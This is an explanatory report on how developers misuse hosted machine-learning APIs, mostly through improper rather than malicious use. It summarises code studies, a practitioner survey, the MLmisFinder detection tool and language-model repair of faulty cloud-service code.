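# How easy access to hosted machine-learning services can lead to misuse, and how providers and customers can limit it

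## What hosted machine-learning services are and what counts as misusing them

A hosted machine-learning service is a trained model, or a set of tools for building one, that runs on a company's computers and that other people use over the internet. Companies that run these services, such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, are called providers. A customer is a person or organisation with an account on the service. Many customers build applications on top of it, and the people who use those applications are end users, who may never deal with the provider. If a hospital adds automatic translation to its appointments website, the hospital is a customer and a patient who reads the site in Urdu is an end user.

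These services exist because machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data instead of following hand-written rules, is hard to do from scratch. *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (Javadi, Cloete and colleagues, 2020) lists what an organisation may lack: enough representative data, enough computing power, and staff with the right expertise. Renting a finished model removes most of these obstacles and most of the upfront cost. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates that running Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model with downloadable files, on one's own hardware required at least eight specialised processors, which cost about $200,000 before paying for servers. Hosting companies offered the same model for $5 per million tokens of input, a token being a word or a piece of one.

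Researchers have many names for hosted machine-learning services, including "machine learning as a service" and "AI as a service". *Artificial Intelligence as a Service* (Lins, Pandl and colleagues, 2021) sorts what providers sell into three layers: computing power and storage at the bottom, programming tools for developers in the middle, and ready-to-use AI software at the top. Most of the concern about misuse is about the top layer, which contains two quite different products.

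One kind of hosted service is the ready-made model, where the customer sends an input and gets a result back, with little or no say in how the model works. Javadi and colleagues found that providers group these services into language (translation, sentiment analysis), speech (transcription, recognising a speaker), vision (finding objects or faces in a picture) and analytics (product recommendations, spotting anomalies). Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude now belong in this category too. In an example from Lins and colleagues, a factory camera photographs each finished product and sends the picture to a vision service, which predicts whether the product has a defect. The factory's developers don't work on the underlying algorithm, because the provider has already made the decisions that require an AI expert.

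The other product is a set of tools that customers use to train their own models. The customer supplies data, and the service guides them through preparing it, choosing a type of model and its settings, training the model, and checking it on separate test data. Once the model passes, the customer can query it much like a ready-made one. Training a model gives the customer more control and usually a better fit to the task, but it involves many more decisions that a novice can get wrong.

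### From sign-up to bill

Newcomers can start using a hosted machine-learning service with little setup. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude* lists two prerequisites for sending a request to Claude, the company's chatbot model. These are an account and an API key. An API, or application programming interface, is the channel through which one program sends requests to another. The key is a secret string that identifies the customer's account.

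The customer saves the key on their own computer and sends a short message to Anthropic's web address. The message contains the key, the name of a model, a limit on the length of the reply and a question. In Anthropic's example, the question is what to search for to learn about recent developments in renewable energy. The provider's computers check that the key is valid and that the account may use the service, then run the model and return its answer. The answer comes with a count of the text processed, which in the example is 21 tokens in and 305 out.

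That count determines the bill. Anthropic's example used an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists the newer Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, so an exchange of the same size would cost about 0.6 cents on that model.

None of these steps requires a conversation with Anthropic or a review of what the customer plans to build. This kind of access, which people get by signing up online, is called self-service access. The service identifies customers mainly by the key, which is tied to an account and doesn't show who is using it. A thief who copies the key can use the service at the customer's expense, and Solaiman and colleagues count stolen and leaked keys among the risks of offering models through an API. Some providers use a more cautious scheme. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, recommends temporary credentials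 for signing requests in its guide *Setting up* and advises against long-term ones.

### Three ways to make the same request

Customers can usually reach the same service by several routes. AWS's *Amazon Translate Developer Guide* (2025) covers the same small job by each route for Amazon Translate, a ready-made translation model, which makes the routes easy to compare.

In the graphical interface, a web page that AWS calls the console, the customer picks a target language and types text into a box, and the translation appears beside it. The customer doesn't need to write code or specify the source language, which the service can detect.

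A customer can translate text with a command-line tool, a program operated by typed commands, by entering one command that gives the two language codes and the text. If the text is "hello, world" and the target language is Spanish, the tool prints "Hola, mundo" and the codes. Command-line tools now include coding agents such as Claude Code, which take instructions in ordinary language and then write and run programs.

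Using the API takes a few lines of code in a language such as Python. A developer can put those lines inside a larger application to translate every incoming message automatically. AWS's *Amazon Translate pricing* lists a price of $15 per million characters for standard text, with two million characters a month free for new customers for a year.

All three routes lead to the same model, and it is easy to move between them. After each translation, the console displays the equivalent API request, ready to copy into a program, so a person who started by clicking can move on to automation in an afternoon. Practitioners also combine the routes. *A Comprehensive Multi-Vocal Empirical Study of ML Cloud Service Misuses* (Ben Amor, Abdellatif and Ghaleb, 2025) reports a survey of 50 practitioners, of whom 70% used APIs and 66% used command lines and graphical interfaces. A web page requires no training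 and suits a handful of requests, but an API, which requires programming, is better suited to sending a million.

### Two meanings of "misuse"

Two groups of researchers write about the misuse of hosted services, and they mean different things by it.

Software engineers use "misuse" to cover mistakes. Ben Amor and colleagues define it as poor practice at any stage of building with a service, from collecting data to monitoring the finished system, and also as breaking the service's usage constraints, including unwritten ones. This report calls this improper use, meaning use that violates a service's technical requirements or good practice, usually by accident.

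One example of misuse is a journal application that comments on its users' moods. It relies on a Google service that returns two numbers for a piece of text: a score, which runs from negative to positive, and a magnitude, which measures how strong the emotion is. Google's model worked correctly, but the developer misinterpreted its output by using only the score, so any average below zero produced a message that the writer might not be having the best of times. Ben Amor and colleagues propose a correction that treats text as neutral when either number is within 0.15 of zero. Under that rule an entry with a score of −0.1 is neutral, whereas the original application would count it as a sign of low mood.

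Researchers who study law, accountability and online abuse mean something different by misuse. Javadi and colleagues at the University of Cambridge are concerned with customers who use a service for inappropriate, controversial or unlawful purposes, such as surveillance of a population. This is harmful use, meaning use that injures other people, or breaks the law or the provider's rules, whether or not the service works as designed. Solaiman and colleagues point to applications that put a simple interface on top of an image generator and produce fake intimate pictures of real people, with minors among both the users and the victims. Such applications can cause harm without any technical fault, and they cause more harm the better they work.

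Some conduct both departs from good practice and harms people. One error that Ben Amor and colleagues catalogue is failing to check a model for fairness, even though cloud providers supply tools for doing so. Suppose a lender trains a loan-screening model on a hosted service without this check, and the model rejects applicants from one ethnic group without good reason. People have then lost loans because the lender skipped the check, even if no one intended that result.

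The two kinds of misuse call for different remedies. Unlike a fraudster, a developer who has misread an output generally wants to know, because the error costs them money or spoils their product, so a warning or a clearer manual may be enough. Harmful use is also harder for the provider to recognise. Javadi and colleagues observe that one customer may use an object-recognition service in a warehouse while another uses the same service for video surveillance. The two customers could send very similar requests, and neither has had to state their purpose.

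### How ease of access might increase misuse

Making a service easier to reach plausibly leads to more misuse of both kinds, but "easier" can refer to several changes that need not have the same effect. The idea that a change increases misuse is a separate hypothesis for each of four such changes, and a documented case can support it or count against it.

Solaiman and colleagues argue that as a system reaches more people, both the number who benefit and the number of potential malicious actors rise. This holds as long as some fraction of any large group will make mistakes or mean harm. The argument is weaker where would-be misusers could have obtained the same ability elsewhere, for instance from an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's service. The relevant measure is then uplift, which is how much more harm a person can do with the service than without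 it.

**Less skill is needed.** The hypothesis here is that easy access lets people with less skill misuse these services. In interviews for *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026), participants worried that easy tools widen the range of people able to cause harm, and cited teenagers' use of "nudification" apps, which generate fake nude images. They also expected more individual fraudsters, much as ready-made software kits had earlier brought more people into scamming. These are informed opinions and partly forecasts, so they show that the concern is common among people close to the problem, but are weaker evidence of the problem's size. Improper use could increase for a similar reason, because a service that developers can use without understanding machine learning will attract developers who do not understand it. The hypothesis would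 be much weaker if the people behind real incidents turned out to be mostly experts.

**Provider and customer have less contact.** AWS requires no contract or minimum commitment for Amazon Translate. Under an older style of selling, a customer might have had to explain a project to a salesperson or an engineer, who could have spotted a misunderstanding or an alarming purpose. Javadi and colleagues argue that on-demand access reduces direct dealings with the provider and, with them, the chances to oversee and intervene. They mention initial consulting and vetting of applications, which some providers already practise, as an alternative. However, the provider of a hosted service still has records of use, if only for billing, and can limit or block an account. A company that publishes a model's files has neither the records nor that power once someone runs them privately. Self-service access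 may therefore reduce human contact while leaving the provider better informed than an open release would.

**Default settings replace deliberate choices.** A team that builds its own system has to decide how it should behave under heavy load. On a hosted service, the provider's preset applies until someone changes it, and a beginner may not know that the setting exists. Ben Amor and colleagues describe a case in Amazon SageMaker, a service for training and running models, where automatic scaling (adding computers as demand rises) is off by default, so an application slows down at busy times unless its developer turns scaling on. At sign-up, AWS offers new users an environment with preconfigured defaults, and offers an advanced route to those who want full control or handle regulated data such as health records. Defaults can also protect people. Several providers can automatically return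 an application to its previous model when a new one performs badly, and Ben Amor and colleagues list switching this feature off as a developer error.

### The rate of misuse and the total

Claims that access increases misuse often don't specify whether they mean the share of users who misuse a service or the number who do. The two can move in opposite directions. For example, a hypothetical service with 10,000 users, 1% of whom misuse it, has 100 misusers. If the provider drops its approval process and the service grows to 100,000 users, most of them casual and harmless, the rate could fall by four fifths, to 0.2%, while the number of misusers doubles to 200. To keep the number at 100, the provider would have to bring the rate down to 0.1%.

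The hypothesized causes would affect the total amount of misuse and its rate differently. A larger population of users raises the total even if the rate stays the same. Reduced contact and poor defaults would mainly raise the rate. Lower skill requirements could do both, by bringing in more users and making each of them more likely to make mistakes. A study that counts the faulty applications in a sample gives a rate. When a provider announces how many accounts it has closed, the figure is only part of a total, and readers can't calculate a rate from it without knowing the number of users.

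Benefits also grow with the number of users. In the invented example, the number of people who use the service without misusing it rises from 9,900 to 99,800. Whether the expansion was worthwhile depends on how much those people gain and how much damage each misuser can do, which the head count doesn't measure. It also depends on whether the provider can still find the misusers, who fall from one user in 100 to one in 500.

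Real services are far larger than this. Google said in its *Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026) that its models were processing more than 16 billion tokens a minute through customers' direct use of its API, up from 10 billion in the previous quarter. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users and that 2.5 million businesses used its products, according to Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). The two companies' figures are not comparable, because Google's measures volume and OpenAI's counts people and firms, and neither measures misuse. But at this scale, even a low rate of misuse could involve many people. If one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users misused it, a purely hypothetical rate, that would be more than 120,000 people a week.

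## How developers use machine-learning services improperly

Most evidence about improper use comes from researchers who read code that developers have published. An early study, *Are Machine Learning Cloud APIs Used Correctly?* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2021), examined 360 open-source applications that call ready-made models from Google or AWS and found at least one improper use in 69% of them.

Wan and colleagues found that in August 2020, more than 35,000 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub used these services, and over 14,000 of them were less than a year old. Many were toy projects, so the team looked through about 1,200 picked at random and kept 360 that tackled a real problem, with 120 each for images, language and speech. Because developers had rarely reported errors, two of the researchers examined every call to a model themselves. When a call looked wrong, they designed an alternative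 and ran the application, or the relevant part of it, to check whether the original was less accurate, slower or more expensive.

*A Replication of Are Machine Learning Cloud APIs Used Correctly* (2021) is the original team's package of data and tools, not an independent repeat of the study, despite its title.

### Eight recurring mistakes

Wan and colleagues sorted the misuses they found into eight patterns. The shares below have different denominators because each covers only the applications where that misuse is possible, so a share for a speech misuse excludes applications that don't handle speech.

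| Mistake | How common it was | Cost in one example |
|---|---|---|
| Calling the wrong service | 5% to 11% of applications using any of three easily confused pairs | About 18% errors in reading handwriting, against almost none |
| Misreading the output | 24 of 62 applications using Google's sentiment service | Unsuitable messages to end users |
| Sending inputs without checking them | 206 of all 360 | A crash when an image is too large |
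| Waiting for a slow version of a service | 7 of 9 using Google's slower speech recognition | 16.5 seconds instead of 8.9 for a voicemail |
| Running tasks in sequence that could run together | 18 of 20 that apply several models to one input | Twice the waiting time |
| Making unnecessary calls | 15 of 60 using speech synthesis | 0.9 seconds and a fee per call |
| Sending needlessly detailed images | 106 of 120 image applications | A longer wait with no gain in accuracy |
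| Sending very short inputs | 6 applications | About $0.50 instead of $0.03 for a minute of audio |

Developers can easily call the wrong machine-learning service because the services overlap. Google offers one model for reading short text in pictures and another for reading whole documents. Both accept the same picture and return text, so picking the wrong one doesn't cause a crash that would alert the developer. Six of 52 developers had made this mistake. The app Whats-In-Your-Fridge had a similar problem. It photographs the inside of a fridge and suggests recipes, but it uses a service that gives one label to the whole picture instead of one that labels each object, so it misses most of the food. Wan and colleagues call such mistakes "accuracy bugs" and warn that developers may blame the provider's model for them.

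Unchecked inputs were far more common. One application used AWS's face-comparison service to decide whether to open a door. AWS rejected images larger than 5 MB, and the application had no code to shrink large photos or handle a rejection, so a sharper camera could have made it useless. An application whose camera takes only small pictures may never need a size check, so readers who doubt that a missing check is an error have reason to discount the 69%. But Wan and colleagues found more than one type of improper use in 133 of the 360 applications, so at least 37% would still have a problem if this pattern didn't count.

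With a synchronous service, a program sends its input and waits for the answer. An asynchronous service queues the job, so the program can do other work in the meantime. Asynchronous services also accept much longer inputs, so developers don't have to split up long recordings. Google's accepted up to 480 minutes of audio, compared with one minute for the synchronous version. But asynchronous services are slower, and most of the applications that used them did nothing else while they waited. One application that writes up meetings took more than eight minutes to process a one-minute recording. It spent nearly seven of those minutes waiting for an asynchronous AWS language service, although the synchronous version did the same work in under a second. The providers' manuals described the benefit of asynchronous services but gave no figures for the delay.

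Better manuals would not have prevented every mistake. Google recommended an image size of 640 by 480 pixels, but most developers ignored it. Wan and colleagues tested the advice by sending Google 100 photographs at several resolutions. Above the recommended size, the wait kept getting longer but accuracy did not improve, and shrinking an image took only 0.03 seconds.

One application paid more than necessary for Google's speech recognition, which billed by rounding each request up to a multiple of 15 seconds. The application cut recordings into clips of one or two seconds and sent them separately. With one-second clips, a minute of speech would use 60 billing units, while a single request for the whole minute would use four. At the highest price in the paper, $9 per 1,000 units, that minute would cost 54 cents instead of 3.6 cents.

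These mistakes count equally towards the 69%, though they differ greatly in seriousness. The fridge app can't do its job. An accessibility tool for a card game works properly, but it has Google generate the words "You won" each time instead of playing a recording, which wastes a second and a small fee.

### A journal app that misjudged its users' moods

JournalBot, the journal app from the previous section, sends a sympathetic message when a user's average score is below zero. Its developer ignored the magnitude in Google's output.

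Google Cloud's *Natural Language API Basics* defines the score as ranging from −1 to 1. The magnitude has no upper limit because it adds up all the emotion in a text, positive and negative, and it tends to grow with the text's length. Wan and colleagues based the corrected rule on Google's documentation. The rule treats a text as neutral when either its score or its magnitude is within 0.15 of zero. The table applies JournalBot's rule and the corrected rule to single posts. The first and last rows use Google's sample values, and the other two use invented values.

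| Post | Score | Magnitude | JournalBot's rule | Corrected rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly negative | −0.6 | 4.0 | Message | Message |
| A flat note about errands | −0.1 | 0.1 | Message | No message |
| A day of highs and lows | −0.05 | 4.0 | Message | No message |
| Clearly positive | 0.8 | 3.0 | No message | No message |

Averaging the scores causes further errors. Suppose a user writes four errand notes that score −0.1 each and one post about a pleasant dinner that scores 0.3. The average is −0.02, so JournalBot sends its message even though the user has written nothing sad. Under the corrected rule, −0.02 is neutral and the app sends no message. Averaging can also hide a negative post. If one post scores −0.6 and another scores 0.8, the average is 0.1 and the app sends no message, although Google would call the first post clearly negative. The corrected rule doesn't prevent this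 unless the developer applies it to each post before averaging.

The correction still fails to distinguish an emotionally turbulent day from a dull one if it labels both neutral. Google Cloud describes a text with a score of 0.0 and a magnitude of 4.0 as mixed, because its strong positive and negative feelings cancel out in the score. A more careful developer would label a text negative if its score is well below zero, neutral if its score is near zero and its magnitude is low, and mixed if its score is near zero and its magnitude is high.

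Magnitude may matter less than the published correction implies when the only question is whether a text is negative. In Google's examples, a single sentence or mention has a magnitude equal to the absolute value of its score, and longer texts accumulate more. A text that scores −0.4 will therefore rarely have a magnitude below 0.15, so the result depends mainly on the neutral band of scores around zero. In a larger count, an automatic checker by Wan and colleagues reported 360 of 975 applications for failing to use both score and magnitude, but some of those developers may have set a sensible cut-off on the score alone. Google Cloud gives the example of treating scores over 0.25 as clearly positive, then lowering the cut-off to 0.15 if testing supports it.

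A developer could easily miss all this. Google removed most of the comments from the sample program in Google Cloud's *Sentiment Analysis Tutorial* to show how short the program is, and put the fuller explanation of the two numbers in the separate guide. A newcomer can therefore get the program working before learning how to read its output.

### Twenty practices, from collecting data to monitoring

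Wan and colleagues studied only ready-made models, but the 2025 catalogue by Ben Amor, Abdellatif and Ghaleb also covers models that customers train on a hosted service. The three researchers reviewed academic papers and the providers' own documentation, then sampled 377 GitHub repositories and analysed 87 of them. They found 290 occurrences of improper use, an average of 3.3 per repository analysed. The catalogue lists 20 types of improper use, and its online version, *ML Cloud Services Misuses*, arranges them by stage of development.

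| Stage | Improper practices |
|---|---|
| Collecting and preparing data | Moving data inefficiently between components; loading items one by one instead of in batches |
| Training | Setting no rule for when to stop; not running experiments in parallel; not using automatic tuning; saving no checkpoints; choosing unsuitable hardware; excluding promising algorithms from an automated search |
| Testing | Misreading output; skipping fairness checks; ignoring mismatches between training and test data; choosing poor measures of success |
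| Deployment | Overwriting a model without keeping versions; choosing the wrong kind of endpoint; switching off automatic rollback; switching off automatic scaling |
| Serving predictions | Ignoring limits on the number of requests; mixing up synchronous and asynchronous services; calling the wrong service |
| Monitoring | Not watching for data drift |

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a partly trained model. Without one, a training job that fails near the end has to start again. An endpoint is the address to which an application sends its requests. Some endpoints respond immediately and others process large batches, so a developer who picks the wrong one may keep end users waiting. Data drift is a gradual change in the inputs a model receives. For example, a model that a shop trained on last year's orders may become less accurate as customers' habits change, without causing an error that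 would reveal the problem.

Some of the 20 misuses in the catalogue produce wrong answers, while at least five mainly waste time or money: inefficient data transfer, loading items one at a time, not running experiments in parallel, not saving checkpoints and choosing poor hardware. By a rough count, 11 of the 20 involve leaving a provider's feature unused or switching it off. The catalogue draws partly on documentation from the providers, who have a commercial interest in customers using more of their services. The advice can still be sound, but a small project may have good reason to skip automatic tuning.

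Whether a practice is misuse also depends on context. *MLmisFinder* (Ben Amor, Selvanayagam and colleagues, 2026) accepts that processing items one at a time is not misuse when an application needs answers in real time. Practitioners in the catalogue's survey also disagreed about which of the 20 practices count as misuse.

The most common types of misuse in the *MLmisFinder* study were missing checks. The team ran an automatic checker for seven of the practices on 817 projects and reported no monitoring for data drift in 97% and no check for mismatched data in 96%. These figures could mean that almost every developer is making a mistake, or that many of the projects don't need these checks. A student's demonstration, for instance, may run for a week and never encounter data that has drifted. The checker also reads only what is in the repository, so it may miss a setting that a developer switched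 on through the provider's web console.

### The same problem with language models

These studies mostly concern older services, which return a label, a score or a transcript. Many applications now use large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which return free text. *Are LLMs Correctly Integrated into Software Systems?* (Shao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) examined 100 open-source applications that combine a language model with a searchable store of documents. It found 546 defects of 18 types, and 77% of the applications had more than three types. A tenth of the applications used Meta's downloadable Llama models, so the sample isn't limited to hosted services.

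Some of the defects resemble the unchecked inputs in the earlier study. PDF-ChatBot, an application that answers questions about documents users upload, accepted scanned pages, but its language model could read only digital text, so the application treated a scan as an empty file. Other defects occur because free text has no fixed format. The finance module of h2oGPT needed answers in JSON, a strict data format, and failed when the model occasionally replied in another format.

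It can be hard to tell whether an error comes from the developer's mistake or the model's weakness. Shao and colleagues tested an application that turns plain requests into database queries, and 24% of the queries it produced for 1,534 requests contained syntax errors. Simple rules, or a second attempt that included the error message, could have repaired about 27% of the faulty queries, and the developer could be blamed for leaving out these fixes. The remaining errors seem to come from the model's weakness. Shao and colleagues also count as defects some behaviour that others might defend, such as a program that plays fictional characters admitting to being an AI when asked.

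A larger and more recent survey looks at settings. Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Code Smells*, searched 692 open-source projects for nine poor practices in calling language models and found at least one in 509 of them, or 74%. "Code smell" is programmers' slang for a sign of poor quality that isn't necessarily a bug. The commonest were:

- **No fixed model version (55% of projects).** A developer can request a model by a general name, which the provider may later point to a newer version, or by a dated name that always refers to the same one. With a general name, an application's behaviour can change although nobody has touched its code.
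- **No stated temperature (44%).** Temperature controls how random the model's answers are. If the developer leaves it out, the provider's default applies, and defaults differ between models.
- **No required output format (44%).** This is the cause of failures like h2oGPT's.
- **No limits on length, waiting time or retries (42%).** A request may then hang, or cost more than the developer expected.

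About 79% of the warnings concerned settings that developers had left to the provider. This is good evidence that developers often accept presets instead of choosing settings deliberately. It is weaker evidence that the presets cause harm, because Chenail-Larcher and colleagues searched the code for missing settings and did not measure what happened when the applications ran. Some omissions may be sensible. A developer may want the newest version of a model automatically, and OpenAI has removed the temperature setting from some of its models, so developers cannot set it. When annotators checked a sample of the search tool's warnings by hand, about 86% were correct. Many of the false warnings arose because a project had put the setting in a different file.

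The similar headline figures from these studies (69%, 77% and 74%) don't show a stable rate of error, because each study counted something different. Wan and colleagues counted applications with at least one mistake that degraded the result, Shao and colleagues counted those with more than three types of defect, and Chenail-Larcher and colleagues counted missing or questionable settings. A study that checked for a longer list of practices would find fault with more projects.

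### What practitioners blame

Code can show that a developer used the wrong service, but seldom why. Ben Amor, Abdellatif and Ghaleb therefore surveyed practitioners, and 50 of the 421 they invited responded. Of these 50, 58% attributed improper use to a poor understanding of what services can do, and 50% to a lack of documentation. Respondents could evidently choose more than one cause.

The order of the two causes means little because so few people answered. The percentages correspond to 29 and 25 people, and even in a random sample of 50, a figure near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The sample also wasn't random, since 88% of those invited did not reply, and people who care about good practice may have been more likely to reply.

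The two explanations are also hard to separate. A developer who misunderstands a service may never have found the right page, or may have found it and not read it. The code studies contain examples of each. Google and AWS published no figures for the delay on asynchronous services, so developers had no easy way to learn about it. Google documented its sentiment scores and preferred image size, but many developers still got them wrong.

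Of the respondents, 70% used APIs and 66% used command lines or graphical interfaces, so at least 36% used both an API and one of the others. This overlap makes it hard to tell whether people who click make more mistakes than people who program. Repository studies can't show this either, because people who use only a web page leave no code for researchers to read.

Ben Amor (2026), in *The Specification, Detection, and Refactoring of Machine Learning Service Misuses*, a master's thesis that includes the survey, examines how practitioners' experience relates to whether they agree that a practice is a misuse and to how often they report misuse. Neither measures how many mistakes the respondents make, so these results can't establish whether improper use is a beginner's problem. Experienced people may report more misuse because they have worked on more projects or are better at recognising it.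 Beginners may report less because they don't notice their own errors, which would fit the scarcity of bug reports that Wan and colleagues found.

The survey's small size also limits what these correlations can show. With 50 respondents, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the survey could easily miss a modest relationship. A researcher who tests 20 practices separately should also expect about one to appear significant by chance, even if experience affects none of them. To find out whether beginners make more errors, researchers would need to match code to the developers who wrote it and compare developers of different experience on similar tasks.

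### Does ease of access cause the errors?

Half or more of the surveyed practitioners gave explanations consistent with the idea that easy access attracts less skilled developers. But neither Wan and colleagues nor the catalogue's researchers compared hosted services with models that developers build themselves, so it is unclear whether an error rate of 69% is high or low for machine-learning software. Developers who use machine-learning libraries, the toolkits for building models, make comparable mistakes. *What causes exceptions in machine learning applications?*, a study of error reports on the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, identifies misused APIs and mismatched data formats among their problems.

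A fair comparison should also consider results. The wrong Google model had an error rate of about 18% on handwriting, which is poor compared with the right one. But a beginner who tried to train a handwriting model from scratch might do far worse, or give up. So easy access could produce many more flawed applications and still leave their users better off than if the applications did not exist.

Wan and colleagues found improper use in small and large applications, new and old, and saw no sign that it declined as software grew or aged. This is mild evidence against blaming beginners, because large, long-lived projects are more likely to have experienced developers. However, the study didn't measure developers' skill, and a beginner's early mistake can survive for years in code that nobody revisits.

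The evidence linking easy access to misuse is stronger for errors that arise because a simple interface hides the model. Alex Cummaudo, a software researcher writing for Deakin University, describes sending the same images to a vision service four months apart. The labels and confidence values had changed, although the requests were the same and the documentation mentioned no change. An application that accepts a label only above a fixed cut-off could start rejecting images it used to accept. Rival services also label the same picture differently. For a picture of a cat asleep on a couch, Google's service returned "toy" or "slide", Microsoft's focused on the indoor setting and Amazon's identified black clothing. A developer who switches providers may therefore break an application whose code looks correct.

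Developers who run their own copy of a model avoid billing rules and limits on requests. They also avoid unannounced changes, because they decide when to replace the model. But they take on other risks, including mistakes in training, which make up six of the 20 practices in the catalogue. Developers who call a ready-made model can't make those mistakes.

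## Finding and preventing improper use

Many improper uses of a hosted service don't crash the application, so developers may never notice them. Several research teams have written programs that search code for these mistakes. One of the broadest is MLmisFinder, which Ben Amor and colleagues designed to detect seven of the 20 practices in the catalogue. It checks Python projects that use AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure by analyzing the code without running it.

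### How MLmisFinder checks a project

MLmisFinder downloads a project from GitHub and parses each Python file into a tree of its parts, such as imported libraries, loops and function calls. From these trees it builds a call graph, a map of which functions call which others. It identifies the provider from the imported libraries; boto3, for example, indicates AWS. It also searches for functions that train or test a model, for requests to web addresses, and for settings in configuration files.

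The program then puts this information into a structure with places for the provider, the configuration, the data and the calls. The structure is the same for all three providers, so one set of rules can cover them all. Each of the seven rules is a short series of yes-or-no checks.

Suppose a shop wants to know the language of 100 customer reviews, and its developer writes this (with simplified names):

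```python
for review in reviews:
    language = detect_language(review)
```

This code sends 100 separate requests. MLmisFinder's rule for missing batch requests first checks whether `detect_language` is on a list of calls for which the provider offers a batch version, which accepts many items at once. If it is, the rule checks whether the call is inside a loop. Here it is, so MLmisFinder reports the second line. The developer can correct the code by sending the reviews in groups. AWS's language service accepted 25 documents per batch when Wan and colleagues studied it, so the shop would need only four requests.

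The rule does not account for how many items the loop handles. A loop over three reviews would trigger the same warning, although batching them would save almost nothing. This may be why only 52% of the practitioners Ben Amor surveyed agreed that failing to batch requests is a misuse, the lowest figure for any practice in the catalogue.

### Accuracy on 107 projects

To test MLmisFinder, three evaluators independently read 107 randomly chosen projects and found 340 instances of the seven misuses. Ben Amor and colleagues then compared the program's warnings with these instances. They report that, on average, 96.7% of the warnings were correct (precision) and the program found 97% of the real misuses (recall). If both averages apply to all 340 instances together, MLmisFinder found about 330 of them and gave about 11 false warnings.

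The table shows the results for each rule and the share of projects that MLmisFinder flagged in a later run on a larger set of 817.

| Misuse | What triggers a warning | Precision | Recall | Share of 817 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not monitoring data drift | No drift-monitoring library, or one that the code never uses | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Ignoring schema mismatches | No validation library, or no comparison of training and test data | 99% | 100% | 97% |
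| Missing batch requests | A call with a batch version inside a loop | 90% | 90% | 48% |
| Mishandling request limits | No code that tracks the limits | 100% | 92.6% | 36% |
| No rule for when to stop training | Training without a stopping rule | 81% | 100% | 24% |
| No checkpoints | Training without saving checkpoints, or without ever restoring them | 80% | 100% | 17% |
| Misreading output | Code that uses only some of the values it needs | 100% | 76.2% | 1.5% |

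A schema is the expected layout of a dataset, including its columns and the type of value in each. A mismatch occurs when, for instance, the test data lacks a column that the training data had.

The published averages are higher than the unweighted means of the seven rows, which are 92.9% for precision and 94.1% for recall. The averages apparently give more weight to common misuses, and MLmisFinder scored best on the two most common. But a tool can easily score well on a misuse that nearly every project contains. If 98% of projects have no drift monitoring, a program that flagged every project without reading any code would have 98% precision and 100% recall.

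Accuracy also depends on who judges the warnings. Ben Amor and colleagues ran an earlier checker for misread sentiment scores, built by Wan and colleagues, on 68 of the projects and judged only 17.3% of its warnings correct. Wan and colleagues had checked 30 of its warnings and found one mistake. The projects differed, but the two teams may also have disagreed about when an application can safely ignore Google's magnitude value.

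### Why MLmisFinder flagged almost every project

Of the 817 projects, MLmisFinder flagged 803 (98%) for not monitoring data drift and 789 (97%) for ignoring schema mismatches, although the paper's introduction gives 97% and 96%. Both rules flag a project when code for the check is missing, which is reasonable evidence of neglect only if the project needs the check and would implement it in its code.

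MLmisFinder can't detect monitoring that a customer switched on in a provider's web console, and Ben Amor and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring may also run in an outside service. The human evaluators read the same files, so they couldn't detect it either. The perfect score for data drift therefore means only that the program and the evaluators agreed about what was in the code, and an application may still have been monitored elsewhere.

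A provider's default settings can also cause MLmisFinder to flag a project wrongly. Amazon's machine-learning service, for example, generates an alert when training and evaluation data have different schemas, unless the developer disables it. A project that relies on this alert may contain no validation library, so MLmisFinder would flag it under the published rule.

Many of the flagged projects may not have needed the checks. The rules for checkpoints and stopping apply only to projects that show signs of training a model, but the rules for drift and schemas apply to every project. An application that only calls a ready-made translation model has no training data of its own to compare with test data. The collection probably includes many such applications, because Ben Amor and colleagues searched GitHub for terms such as "Azure cognitive service", Microsoft's name for its ready-made models.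 Drift can still harm these applications if their inputs change, but there is little reason to check for it in an application that always uses the same dataset.

An earlier manual count for the catalogue was much lower, with drift monitoring recorded as missing in only about 50 of the 377 projects sampled. The samples differ, but the gap suggests that the result depends heavily on whether someone first asks if monitoring is relevant. The figures from the 817 projects are good evidence that public code rarely contains these checks, but they don't show how many developers neglected a check they needed.

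### Checkers that look for a visible mistake

A checker is more reliable when the mistake appears in the code. Wan and colleagues wrote one that finds programs which call an asynchronous service and then do nothing but wait for the answer. It flagged 203 of 246 applications that used Google's asynchronous speech recognition, and a manual check of 30 warnings found no false alarms. However, it missed about 35 applications, since only eight of the 43 it didn't flag did other work while they waited.

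Another of their checkers looks for applications that pay a service to speak the same fixed words each time. It traces the text backwards through the program to check whether the text can change. After excluding code used only for testing, Wan and colleagues found this waste in 279 of 1,629 applications. Four of the 60 warnings they sampled were wrong, one of them because the application already saved and reused the audio.

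Checkers for language-model code also miss mistakes. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues measured a recall of 71.8% for theirs, so it missed more than a quarter of the poor practices that people found in a sample of 381 files.

### Automatic repair

Ben Amor's thesis also describes an attempt to correct the misuses with language models. Ben Amor gave four models the faulty code and a description of the misuse, and told them to change as little as possible and keep the same cloud service. Two annotators read 76 repairs from each model. They accepted a repair only if it fixed the whole problem, left unrelated code alone, invented no functions and came with an accurate summary of the changes.

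| Model | Accepted repairs | Average time per repair |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 82% | 4 seconds |
| Qwen3-32b | 67% | 10 seconds |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.6% | 8 minutes |
| Gemma 7B | 1.3% | 7.5 minutes |

Llama often tidied the formatting without fixing the misuse, while Gemma called functions that don't exist. The times can't be compared fairly because these two models ran on an ordinary workstation and the other two on a hosted service. All four are small open-weight models, much weaker than those behind current coding agents, so newer models would probably do better.

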